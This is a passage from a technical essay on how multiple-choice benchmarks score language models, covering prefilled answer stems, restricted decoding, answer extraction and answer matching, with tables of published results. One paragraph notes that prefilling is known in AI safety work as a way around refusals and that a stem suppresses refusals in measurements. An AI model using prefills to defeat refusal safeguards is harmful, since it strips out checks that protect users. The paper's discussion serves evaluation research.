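| Zephyr 7B | −4.0 | +3.4 | 65.8% | 89.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | −4.1 | +3.0 | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | −1.2 | +2.4 | 85.9% | 97.0% |
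| Ministral 8B | −4.0 | +1.8 | 37.1% | 55.3% |

The stem helped every model on average, while the instruction made half of them worse. Across the 112 combinations of model and column, the stem beat the instruction in 96, tied in six and lost in ten. The Gemma models had the most room to improve because they always began their replies with "The".

Accuracy fell in seven of the 112 combinations, although Cappelletti and colleagues call the gains consistent across all models and datasets. The only large drop was from 77.5% to 64.3%, for Gemma 7B on Moral Stories, a test of moral decision-making. The instruction also lowered Gemma 7B's score there, to 65.7%. Zephyr on OpenBookQA and Qwen2 on MC-TACO, which tests reasoning about time, each lost 2.2 points. Qwen2 on RACE and SciQ, Gemma 7B on LogiQA, and Mistral Nemo on Story Cloze each lost less than half a point.

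A stem doesn't guarantee a letter either. Phi-4 still gave some other token the highest probability on 59% of MMLU questions. The space at the end of the stem may be part of the reason, since a lone space followed by a bare letter is rare in training text (see the previous section). On Social IQa, a test of social reasoning, the stem made Ministral less likely to rank a label first (from 94.3% to 71.5%), though its accuracy among the labels rose slightly. An evaluator should therefore still compute the option mass after the stem.

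The wording of the stem mattered little on most benchmarks. Cappelletti and colleagues tried ten versions, from "I choose:" to a sentence of more than twenty words, and average accuracy was usually within a point or two of the default stem's. Moral Stories was again the exception. Mistral Nemo's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 9 points across the stems, and Gemma 7B averaged 70.4%, about 6 points higher than with the default stem but still lower than with no stem.

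The main results probably contain an error, because they conflict with the ten-stem results. With the default stem, Zephyr scores 87.3% on RACE and Phi-4 scores 73.4%. Averaged over the ten stems, which include the default, Zephyr scores 73.4% and Phi-4 scores 87.2%, both with standard deviations of about 0.3 points. With a spread that small, the default-stem score can't be 14 points from the average. The same reversal appears on ARC-Easy and LogiQA, so the two models' figures were probably swapped in all three columns. The scores without a stem are close to the default-stem scores, which suggests that they were swapped too. If so, correcting the error changes the two models' average gains by less than a point.

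Prefilling also improved calibration. Cappelletti and colleagues tested four models on four benchmarks using adaptive calibration error, a variant of the ECE described earlier that sorts each option's probabilities into bins with equal counts. The error fell for all 16 model-benchmark pairs, for example from 0.206 to 0.129 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Log loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers most heavily, also fell for all 16. The Brier score improved for 14 and worsened slightly for two.

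They looked for misinterpretation, where a reply opens with "A" as an ordinary word, by counting the different tokens that came immediately after an option label. Their results imply about 42 such tokens for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU without the stem and about five with it. A label followed by a full stop or the end of the reply is probably an answer, but when many different tokens follow, some of the labels may be the first words of sentences. The drop is what we would expect if the stem had removed most misreadings, though the count can't identify which replies were misread.

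Cappelletti and colleagues also let the models answer freely and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B or a specialised extraction model assign each reply to an option. Accuracy after the stem was usually about as high as accuracy from free replies, and sometimes higher. But with Llama 3.1 70B as the classifier, free replies were clearly more accurate on MathQA and ARC-Challenge, where models benefit from working through the problem first. The similar accuracies are limited evidence that the two methods agree, because the study did not compare answers to individual questions. The classifiers also had to choose exactly one option for every reply, so no reply could be recorded as a refusal.

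### What the score describes after a stem

A stem changes what the evaluator is measuring. Let $o$ run over all the openings a reply could have that are as long as the stem. A user's chance of reading answer $a$ is then

$$t(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,o),$$

where $P(a\mid x,o)$ is the chance that a reply with that opening ends in $a$. Prefilling with a stem $s$ replaces the whole sum with the single term $P(a\mid x,s)$ and gives it full weight, however small $P(s\mid x)$ may be. The option mass after the stem can be close to one even if the model would almost never have begun that way. The chain rule gives the probability of the stem itself, so an evaluator with access to token probabilities can check how unusual the imposed opening is.

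The prefilled stem can remove refusals. The invented model declined to answer in 18% of its sampled replies, and all of these refusals began with "I". After "The correct option is:" that token has a probability of 0.01, so most of the refusals disappear from the result. Cappelletti and colleagues took prefilling from the AI safety literature, where it is known as a way around refusals. Losing the refusals may be acceptable in a study of what a model knows, but a study of opinions or willingness to help would lose part of what it is meant to measure.

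The stem can also remove the reasoning a model would have written before its answer, in which case the letter read after "my answer is:" is a guess made without that reasoning. One remedy is to insert the stem later. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) lets a model reason and inserts the start of a structured answer after each step, recording the scores of A, B, C and D each time. The last reading is much closer to the answer a user would get than one taken at the start of the reply.

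Asking for reasoning but scoring the letters immediately combines the drawbacks of both approaches. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision--Language Models* (2026) tested this on 4,241 questions, and the top-ranked option was A, or the first one listed, on 94.08% of them. When the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, that share fell to 42.09% and accuracy was 75.24%, with 215 unreadable replies counted as errors. Among eleven prompt endings, those that called for an answer, such as "Answer:", worked well with immediate scoring, while those that invited the model to continue did much worse, so a stem has to make a letter the natural next word.

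Even then, the model may give one letter and later change its answer. Lei and colleagues collected 22,748 replies from three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash that continued from a prefilled "The answer is". They separated replies that stop after the answer from those that continue, and included a category for replies that later give a different answer. First-token scoring would record the first answer in every case.

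A model may also detect that it did not write the opening. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserts text into replies to harmless either-or questions, such as whether to drink from a ceramic mug or a glass tumbler, and records whether the model accepts, resists or detects the insertion. The inserted text supports one of the options, unlike a neutral stem. But the model still treats a neutral opening as evidence about the reply it is giving, and a phrase such as "after careful reflection" carries some meaning.

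How much this matters depends on the purpose. In the forecasting experiment from the previous section, the model had been answering the wrong question at the scored position, so the stem replaced an opening that was not relevant to the experiment. In a test of how a chatbot responds to users, a stem replaces part of the response the test is meant to measure.

### Restricted answers and real survey respondents

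Restricted decoding has its best results in a different task, predicting how people answer surveys. Ahnert and colleagues' study of 32 million simulated responses from ten models, discussed earlier, compared eight methods. Three of them used token probabilities: ordinary first-token scoring, a version that limited the model to tokens from the options, and a version with the same limit that also added the stem "My answer is".

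Three other methods had the model generate a restricted reply in JSON, a data format that programs can read easily. In restricted choice, the reply contained only a field for the chosen option. Restricted reasoning added a free-text field for reasoning before the choice. In the verbalised distribution, the model wrote a probability for every option instead of choosing one. The remaining two methods had the model write freely and then classify its own text, either as one option or as a distribution over all of them.

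The table gives regression coefficients for predicting individuals. Each is the difference in F1 score from ordinary first-token scoring, adjusted for the model and the layout of the options. Differences marked "n.s." are not statistically significant. The last column gives Fleiss's kappa for models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, which measures how well a model's answers agreed when the options appeared as full text or with labels, in the original or reversed order. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

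| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token scoring | reference | reference | reference | reference | 0.27 |
| First token, restricted | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.066 (n.s.) | −0.032 | 0.53 |
| Stem, restricted | 0.013 (n.s.) | 0.069 | 0.059 (n.s.) | −0.021 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | 0.148 | 0.242 | 0.218 | 0.015 (n.s.) | 0.74 |
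| Restricted reasoning | 0.138 | 0.219 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.69 |
| Verbalised distribution | 0.118 | 0.233 | 0.216 | 0.011 (n.s.) | 0.60 |
| Free text, one option | 0.127 | 0.215 | 0.184 | 0.037 | 0.76 |
| Free text, distribution | 0.114 | 0.212 | 0.177 | 0.018 | 0.69 |

Restricted choice predicted individuals best in all three elections. Restricted reasoning did best on social attitudes and was slightly ahead when Ahnert and colleagues pooled the four surveys. Choosing between these two therefore matters much less than choosing either over first-token scoring. Restricted choice was also nearly as stable across layouts as classified free text, and it used far less computing time. Models of 1 to 3 billion parameters gave unstable answers with every method.

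The stem helped little, in contrast to the results of Cappelletti and colleagues. On the 2016 vote, adding it to a restricted vocabulary removed most of the gain from the restriction. Restricted choice, however, has its own stem, because the program forces the model to write the opening bracket and the name of the answer field before the option. The prompt for restricted choice tells the model to use that format, whereas the prompt used with "My answer is" asked for only the option. This difference could explain why restricted choice worked better than "My answer is", though the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

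Some of the gain from restriction is automatic, because Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid responses as wrong. But a restricted first token also has to be valid, and on the 2016 vote that method gained only 0.082, compared with 0.148 for restricted choice. Valid output alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

For groups, such as women or residents of one state, the verbalised distribution matched people's answers best overall. Compared with first-token scoring, it reduced the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions by 0.219 for the 2017 German election and by 0.296 for 2025, while its reduction of 0.028 for the US election was not significant. On the attitude questions, it reduced the Wasserstein distance by 0.016. Classified free text was slightly better for the 2025 election, reducing the total variation distance by 0.319. A written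 distribution has an advantage at this task because it can express uncertainty about a person, which a single choice can't.

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a paper on survey software with two of the same authors, reanalyses the same responses with restricted choice as the reference. First-token scoring matched groups worse in both German elections (by 0.147 and 0.194), about equally well in the US election, and slightly better on the attitude questions. The paper still advises against methods based on token probabilities, as Ahnert and colleagues do.

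These rankings show how closely each method matches people's answers, not how well it captures what a model would say. The prompt told the model to act as a political scientist and predict how a described person would respond. A model answering for itself might refuse or express a view few voters share, and a method that reported this accurately would score badly. Ahnert and colleagues say their results don't cover benchmarking or studies of models' own values. Their findings are a good reason to use restricted choice when simulating a survey, but they don't support treating a forced choice as the model's opinion.

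### Does a restricted format cost accuracy?

Developers who need structured replies have long suspected that the format makes models less accurate. Any loss could come from asking for the format, from restricting the vocabulary to enforce it, or from both, and recent studies disagree on which.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of restricting decoding by comparing replies with neither, with the request alone, and with both. They tested six open and four commercial models on mathematics, science and logic problems, in four formats. Among the open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and adding the restriction lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone.

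On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, Qwen3-32B scored 7.1 points lower when asked for JSON and 7.4 points lower when its vocabulary was also restricted. Most of the losses on that benchmark were not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on it did not drop, and newer commercial models generally kept their accuracy when asked for a format. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception once restriction was added. When forced to write in XML, another structured format, it scored 59.4 points lower on mathematics and often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a remark that it should now solve the problem.

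Verma found nearly the opposite division on 200 school-level maths problems, with five runs per condition.

| Model | Free reply | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Two of the three models did better when asked for JSON. Enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 25.3. Other results vary as widely. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a benchmark of data formats, restricting the vocabulary raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75% but lowered that of the very large Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%.

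Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that restriction on its own cannot hurt. If the correct answer $y^{*}$ is among the permitted ones, then

$$P_C(y^{*}\mid x,R)=\frac{P(y^{*}\mid x,R)}{\prod_t Z_t}\ \ge\ P(y^{*}\mid x,R),$$

because each $Z_t$ along the path to $y^{*}$ is at most one. $R$ is the reasoning the model has already written. In their experiments, which used the same prompt and format with and without restriction, restricted decoding matched or beat free decoding. The most reliable gains, up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers, for example by allowing only four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names.

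The proof is correct, but it assumes that the reasoning is fixed and that a free reply is right only if it has the expected format. In the invented question, restricting the vocabulary raises the probability of A from 0.03 to 0.30, as the formula requires. But 61% of the model's free replies reach A, most of them after opening with "Sure", so for someone who reads the replies, the restriction cuts the model's accuracy by about half.

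This may also be how Llama lost 25 points. If it was working through the problems before writing the JSON, enforcing the format from the first token would have removed that work and changed $R$. Verma doesn't report whether this happened. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) similarly argues that small models may need to write down intermediate steps, and may produce a wrong answer in a valid format if the format leaves no room for them.

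Letting the model reason before it has to follow a format avoids most of the loss. When Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely and then convert their own answers in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons with the one-step method and worsened in two. For a multiple-choice question, the second step can restrict the model to choosing the option letter that matches its free reply. But if the permitted labels don't include one for refusals, the model will still convert a refusal to A, B, C or D.

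## Scoring the text the model writes

Scoring the written reply avoids the problems of first-token scoring but requires extracting the answer from the text, which introduces its own errors. Wang and colleagues tested several extraction methods on the opinion-survey replies they had used to calculate their mismatch rates. One annotator assigned 2,070 replies from five chat models to the listed options, a second checked the labels, and the researchers set aside a fifth of the replies for testing.

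| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Search for a letter followed by a full stop | 55% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, prompted without examples | 35% |
| The same model, with four labelled examples in the prompt | 72% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

The letter search classified 72% of Llama 2 13B's replies correctly, but only 25% of Llama 2 7B's. The 7B model refused more often, and a refusal in the model's own words usually contains no letter.

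Wang and colleagues read the classifier's verdict from the first token of its output, at least in the four-example and fine-tuned versions. If they also did this for the version without examples, the 35% may partly reflect opening words that come before the verdict, which is the problem they were studying.

A wrong label can create or hide a mismatch only on its own question, so if an extractor errs on a share $e$ of replies, the measured mismatch rate is within $e$ of the true one. At 99% accuracy the measured rate can be off by up to one percentage point. At 55% it can be off by up to 45 points, enough to make most of the published rates meaningless. The 99% applies to survey replies from the same five models that supplied the training data. It is also slightly too high, because a reply naming two options counted as correctly labelled if the classifier returned either one.

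### Patterns, prompted models and trained extractors

Most evaluation programs extract answers with regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "Answer:" followed by a capital letter. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, compared the patterns in three programs with GPT-4 and with small models that they had trained for extraction. The test replies came from eight models on 11 tasks that the training data did not cover, and people had labelled them all. These are the results for questions with lettered options:

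| Method | Right answer extracted | Reply graded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEval's patterns | 59.5% | 78.4% |
| EleutherAI harness's patterns | 65.9% | 81.2% |
| OpenCompass's patterns | 77.5% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 65.8% | 90.2% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5% | 97.5% |

A program can misread which option a reply chose and still grade the reply correctly. If the correct answer is A and the reply chose B, it gets no point even if the program reads it as C. Opinion surveys have no correct answers, so every misread label changes the result. GPT-4 also used a different prompt for each column.

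The failures can be extreme. On the GSM8K school maths problems, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 80.3% with the harness's patterns, 77.0% with OpenCompass's and 2.2% with UltraEval's. It scored 80.2% with xFinder.

Patterns are still unreliable with newer models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 open models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer. On multiple-choice questions, patterns lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and its average rank by almost 18 places. Only half a point of the lost accuracy came from replies in which the program found no answer. The rest came from replies in which it found an answer but failed to match it to the reference. Gemma 3 models lost almost nothing, so a comparison of the two families using these patterns would be unreliable.

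Prompted models have improved greatly since Wang and colleagues' test. The next table shows how often each grader in the 2026 study, given the reference answer, correctly judged whether a reply was right. GPQA is the set of graduate-level science questions.

| Grader | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 88.1% | 88.7% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, prompted | 50.2% | 56.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned | 94.3% | 87.5% | 82.0% |
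| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 98.6% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Trained classifier, 0.21B | 98.5% | 96.4% | 93.5% |

The small classifier has an advantage because the same large model, Nemotron-Super, produced both its training labels and the labels it was tested against. The classifier may therefore have learned some of Nemotron's mistakes. Those mistakes seem to be few, since human graders agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of 3,212 labels. This kind of grader also can't measure a mismatch rate, because it reports only whether the reply is right.

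### Replies that fit no single option

Some replies have no correct label for an extractor to find. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four annotators read 1,000 replies to questions from a corrected version of MMLU. They marked 58 as having no valid answer:

- 23 gave conflicting answers.
- 15 ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.
- 12 gave an answer outside the list or did not engage with the question.
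- 6 were refusals.
- 2 attached the wrong letter to an option's text.

One reply in the survey data of Wang and colleagues gave the answer "C. A little more positively or D. A lot more positively". A program that takes the first match records C and one that takes the last records D, but the annotators in the newer study would have recorded neither.

In another case, the question asked on which continent people have found most Venus figurines. The reply explained that most come from Europe, but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Any pattern that looks for "Answer:" would extract B, while a reader who trusts the explanation would take the answer to be Europe, option A.

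A wrong answer that isn't among the options can still earn a point. One question asked for the probability that, of two whole numbers picked at random from 1 to 10, neither is the square of the other. The options were 0.64, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.95. The model calculated 0.91 and wrote that no option matched. An extractor that chose the nearest option would select 0.95, the correct answer, and give the model a point for a wrong calculation.

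If a model writes "A. Paris" when Paris is option C, how to score the answer depends on what the test is for. The model has named the capital of France correctly but failed at symbol binding, which is matching an answer to its letter. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether the letter or the text counts, and apply that rule to every model.

### How the prompt changes the measurement

Molfese and colleagues used these labels to test answer extraction under four prompts. They ran eight instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens per reply. One prompt gave only the question and options, one asked for reasoning first, one fixed the answer's format, and one included five solved examples. They extracted answers with 18 patterns and with xFinder. For first-token scoring, they prefilled the reply with "Answer:" and scored the option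 letters as the next token.

They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies that get the same label from both and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The table gives kappa times 100. The last column counts the replies without a valid answer among the 250 for each prompt.

| Prompt | Patterns | First token | xFinder 8B | Between annotators | No valid answer |
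|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 90.7 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 | 16 |
| Reasoning first | 84.3 | not applicable | 89.7 | 97.0 | 29 |
| Fixed format | 97.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 5 |
| Five examples | 97.3 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 8 |

First-token scoring agreed well with the text when the prompt fixed the format, and much less when it didn't. If chance agreement is about a quarter, a kappa of 74.7 means the first-token letter differed from the written answer in roughly one reply in five. The stem made a letter the natural next token but did not prevent these mismatches, since the human labels came from replies written without it.

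Averaging the published scores of the eight models on all 5,700 questions gives these accuracies:

| Prompt | Patterns | First token | xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 57.8% | 58.2% | 59.7% |
| Reasoning first | 57.6% | not applicable | 60.3% |
| Fixed format | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| Five examples | 60.3% | 60.5% | 60.7% |

Reasoning seems to make no difference compared with a fixed format when patterns are used to extract the answers, but it adds 2.4 points when xFinder is used. The discrepancy is larger for some models. When Llama 3.2 1B reasons, its score drops from 44.2% to 38.8% with patterns but rises slightly with xFinder, from 44.3% to 44.9%. Reasoning mainly makes this model's answers harder to find, which a researcher using only patterns would mistake for worse performance.

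An evaluator therefore has to balance easy extraction against the model's best performance. A fixed format made every extraction method reliable, but it lowered scores measured with xFinder by 1.8 points relative to the bare question, and by about 2.5 points in science and mathematics. The choice of prompt made little difference in the humanities, where the models mostly needed to recall facts.

### Extractors that answer the question themselves

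xFinder had the best agreement with people overall, but it often chose an option when the annotators had found no valid answer. To test this weakness, Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning contradicts their final answer and another 1,000 that argue for several answers. The larger xFinder recognised only 1.9% of the first group and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer. The smaller one recognised less than 1% of each.

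These are deliberately difficult cases. Conflicting answers made up 2.3% of the natural replies and 4.4% of those with reasoning, which limits how far this fault alone can shift an average score. It could still matter when comparing two models whose scores differ by a point or two.

In a second, more troubling test, Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder replies that listed all the options and stated that one was correct, without indicating which. On ARC, the larger xFinder assigned an option to 67.6% of these replies, and 82.3% of the options it assigned were correct. The replies contained no answer, so the extractor must have supplied one from its own knowledge. In ordinary use, such an extractor would raise the score of a model that rambles without choosing an answer. Evaluators can check any extractor the same way by giving it empty or evasive replies and counting how many it assigns a letter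 to.

### Cost, reproducibility and correction

Patterns cost almost nothing to run, and others can reproduce their results if the researchers publish them, but they can extract the wrong answer from a reply. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) prints its full set of patterns, which ignore capitalization. Applied literally, they extract W from "My answer would be C" because it is the first letter after "answer". The study avoids such errors by also sending every reply to GPT-4o mini, whose reading takes precedence.

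*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reverses the order, applying its patterns first and calling a model only when they find nothing. This saves money, but when a pattern finds the wrong letter, no model checks it.

Training an extractor requires labelled replies, but running it afterwards takes little compute. The classifier from *BERT-as-a-Judge* took about 20 GPU-hours to train and takes roughly a fifth of a second per reply on a laptop processor. For 200 lettered questions, the smaller xFinder took 10 seconds on one GPU, while GPT-4 cost $1.34 at 2024 prices. Anyone can rerun a classifier whose weights are public, but if a company changes or withdraws a hosted model, nobody can reproduce the original labels exactly.

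Whichever extractor an evaluator uses, a hand-labelled sample can both measure its error and correct for it. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) extracted answers with a prompted Qwen3 model, found a kappa of 0.94 against human labels, and then applied a method known as prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate of accuracy is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j),$$

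where $f$ is 1 if the program marks a reply correct, $y$ is 1 if a person does, $N$ is the number of replies and $n$ is the size of a random hand-labelled sample. Suppose a program marks 62% of 10,000 replies correct. In a sample of 200, it marks 124 correct and a person marks 130. The correction adds 6/200, or 3 points, for an estimate of 65%. The sample has to include every model under comparison, because an extractor may misread one model far more often than another.

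### When the model reasons first

If a model reasons before it answers, the first token of its reply belongs to the reasoning, and the model settles on an option later. An evaluator can score the letters after the reasoning ends, but that score, like a score after a stem, is conditional on only one of the many texts the model could have written first. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning texts lead to A and 40% lead to C, and the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever letter it reached. Each score would look almost certain, yet a user would have about a 40% chance of being told C. To estimate the spread of answers, the evaluator has to sample the reasoning several times and average the letter probabilities.

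*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models gave their chosen option a higher probability when they reasoned before answering, and that the increase was larger when the choice was wrong. Calibration became worse for most of the models.

Scoring the option letters after the model has written its reasoning can still be a good way to extract its answer. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran five open reasoning models on MMLU and extracted their answers with five sets of patterns. The accuracy ranking of the three Qwen3 models depended on the set used, and the smallest, Qwen3-8B, came first with two of the sets. Jo and colleagues then gave each model its question and its own output again, followed by "Answer:", and scored the options at that point. Accuracy was between 1.2 points (for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) and 5.0 points (for Qwen3-32B) higher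 than with each model's best set of patterns, and the three Qwen3 models now ranked in order of size.

Higher accuracy doesn't prove better extraction, because the model might be solving the question again in the second pass. To check, Jo and colleagues hand-labelled 300 outputs on which the two methods disagreed, and the second pass matched the human labels far more often. They concede that the second pass sometimes contradicts an answer the model had stated explicitly. The risk is probably greatest for unfinished reasoning. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs reached the 4,096-token limit before the reasoning was finished, so any answer to those questions comes partly from the evaluator.

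Models often give the same answer with and without reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran 12 models on three benchmarks both ways. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations, though most models kept their original answer far more often than chance would predict. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found that on about half of multiple-choice questions, the answer read after each step of reasoning always matched the one given without reasoning. On the other half, the answer changed at least once, so an immediate score can't stand in for the final answer on every question.

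The stable half probably includes many easy questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that models were rarely committed to their wrong answers from the start. An immediate score may therefore be least informative about the mistakes a reasoning model will make.

Evaluators can't get an immediate answer from some models. Balepur and colleagues tried to switch off reasoning in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Thinking by inserting a statement that the thinking was finished, but the models kept reasoning. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports that GPT-5.6 on Amazon's Bedrock service rejects the settings for both reasoning effort and temperature, so an evaluator can't request greedy decoding either.

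First-token scoring also needs token probabilities, which companies often limit or withhold. For an evaluator comparing models from several companies, text may be the only output available from all of them. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, asked GPT, Gemini, Claude and Cohere models for a structured written choice, though its stated reason was that first-token probabilities are brittle.

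### A listed question is not an open one

Even when an answer is extracted perfectly, the model has chosen it from a list, which most users don't supply. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, show that the options alone can contain clues to the correct answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It got 39% right on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, it got 83%. A model that sees the question might not use these clues, but its score doesn't show whether it did.

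Their alternative is answer matching. The tested model answers the question in its own words, without seeing the options, and a second model judges whether the response means the same as the reference answer. For hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker could grade Qwen2.5-7B's free answers. Chandak and colleagues compared each method's grades with the checker's using Scott's $\pi$, a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa.

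| Method | Agreement ($\pi$) |
|---|---|
| Sequence scoring, options not shown | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

For multiple choice, 85% of the disagreement came from questions the model got right with a list of options and wrong without one. Multiple-choice scoring measures an easier task, so these cases are not malfunctions. Comparing a response with a known answer is also much easier than judging it without one, which is why a very small matcher outperformed a very large judge.

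Results were similar on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where recent matchers agreed with human graders of the free responses about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Without options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and several models changed places in the rankings. Across 17 models, matching cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer replies when given options, and the extra text cost more than the matcher.

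The method applies to fewer questions than these figures suggest. Many questions make no sense without their options, or have several correct answers. Removing them cut the two datasets by more than half and raised the share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could exploit the matcher by giving vague or multiple answers, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a safeguard.

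Answer options don't always raise scores. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed them from a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Reasoning models improved substantially, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. The timing of the options may matter as much as their presence. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores tracked free-text performance well if the models reasoned only before they saw the options. When large models could reason after seeing the options, they tended to score significantly higher than they did in free text.

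Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that multiple choice should no longer be the standard evaluation format. By their count, 32% of the tasks in HELM, 71% of those in GPT-4's technical report and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard are multiple choice. Yet they estimate that only 7.2% of queries in a collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare things, which is the nearest equivalent to choosing from a list. They argue that choosing an answer is a different skill from producing one, and that models good at one aren't reliably good at the other.

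The usage figures alone are not conclusive, since a test can predict performance on tasks it doesn't resemble. The evidence from answer matching is stronger because it compares the two formats on the same questions. The three researchers would keep multiple choice for testing comprehension and the checking of objective facts. For other purposes, they propose short answers without options, or a choice with an explanation that the evaluator also grades.

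An easier change is to keep the options and ask for a different kind of response. *Check The Scoreboard* tested six such schemes on its 31 models. In one, the model may abstain, and a wrong answer on a question with $n$ options loses $1/(n-1)$ of a point, so random guessing gains nothing on average. In another, the model gets feedback when it is wrong and can try again, for fewer points each time. Scores from the second scheme often predicted users' preferences on LLM Arena, a public site where people vote between models' replies, better than ordinary accuracy did.

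## What first-token probabilities can still measure

An evaluator may want a multiple-choice score to measure a model's knowledge, its confidence in an answer, or what it will write to a user. Written replies show directly what a user will read, but they are weaker evidence of knowledge and confidence. A model can decline to give an answer it has learned, and a small model may have learned more than it can put into a readable sentence. A reply of "B" also looks the same whether the model gave that letter a probability of 0.4 or 0.99. Probabilities can therefore be more useful than text for measuring knowledge and confidence, though the option letters are not always the right thing to score.

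### Asking a model about language, or measuring it

A researcher can test whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The researcher can also quote those words in a question about what comes next, and compare the same two probabilities after the question. A model that handled the question perfectly would give identical results both ways. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested whether real models give matching results, using three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on four tasks.

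| Task | Direct measurement | Measurement after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Probability of a sentence's real last word | Probability of that word after asking what comes next |
| Word comparison | "arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | The same two words, after asking which is likelier |
| Sentence judgement | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | "Yes" against "No", after asking whether one sentence is good English |
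| Sentence comparison | The same two sentences | "1" against "2", after asking which sentence is better |

Direct measurement gave the best results in nearly every case. The main exception was a small test in Mandarin with one GPT-3.5 model, where direct sentence comparison was about 60% accurate and asking the model questions was about 80% accurate. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may score isolated Chinese sentences badly and benefit from the extra Chinese text in the question. The two kinds of measurement also correlated less as the task and the question moved further from plain next-word prediction.

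Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a question about grammar does not prove that it lacks the grammar. They compare this to the linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). The linguist Roni Katzir disputes the comparison, arguing that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time or resources would not help it recover from an error as they help a person. Hu and Levy still recommend prompting for open-ended replies and for questions that are hard to turn into a comparison of strings.

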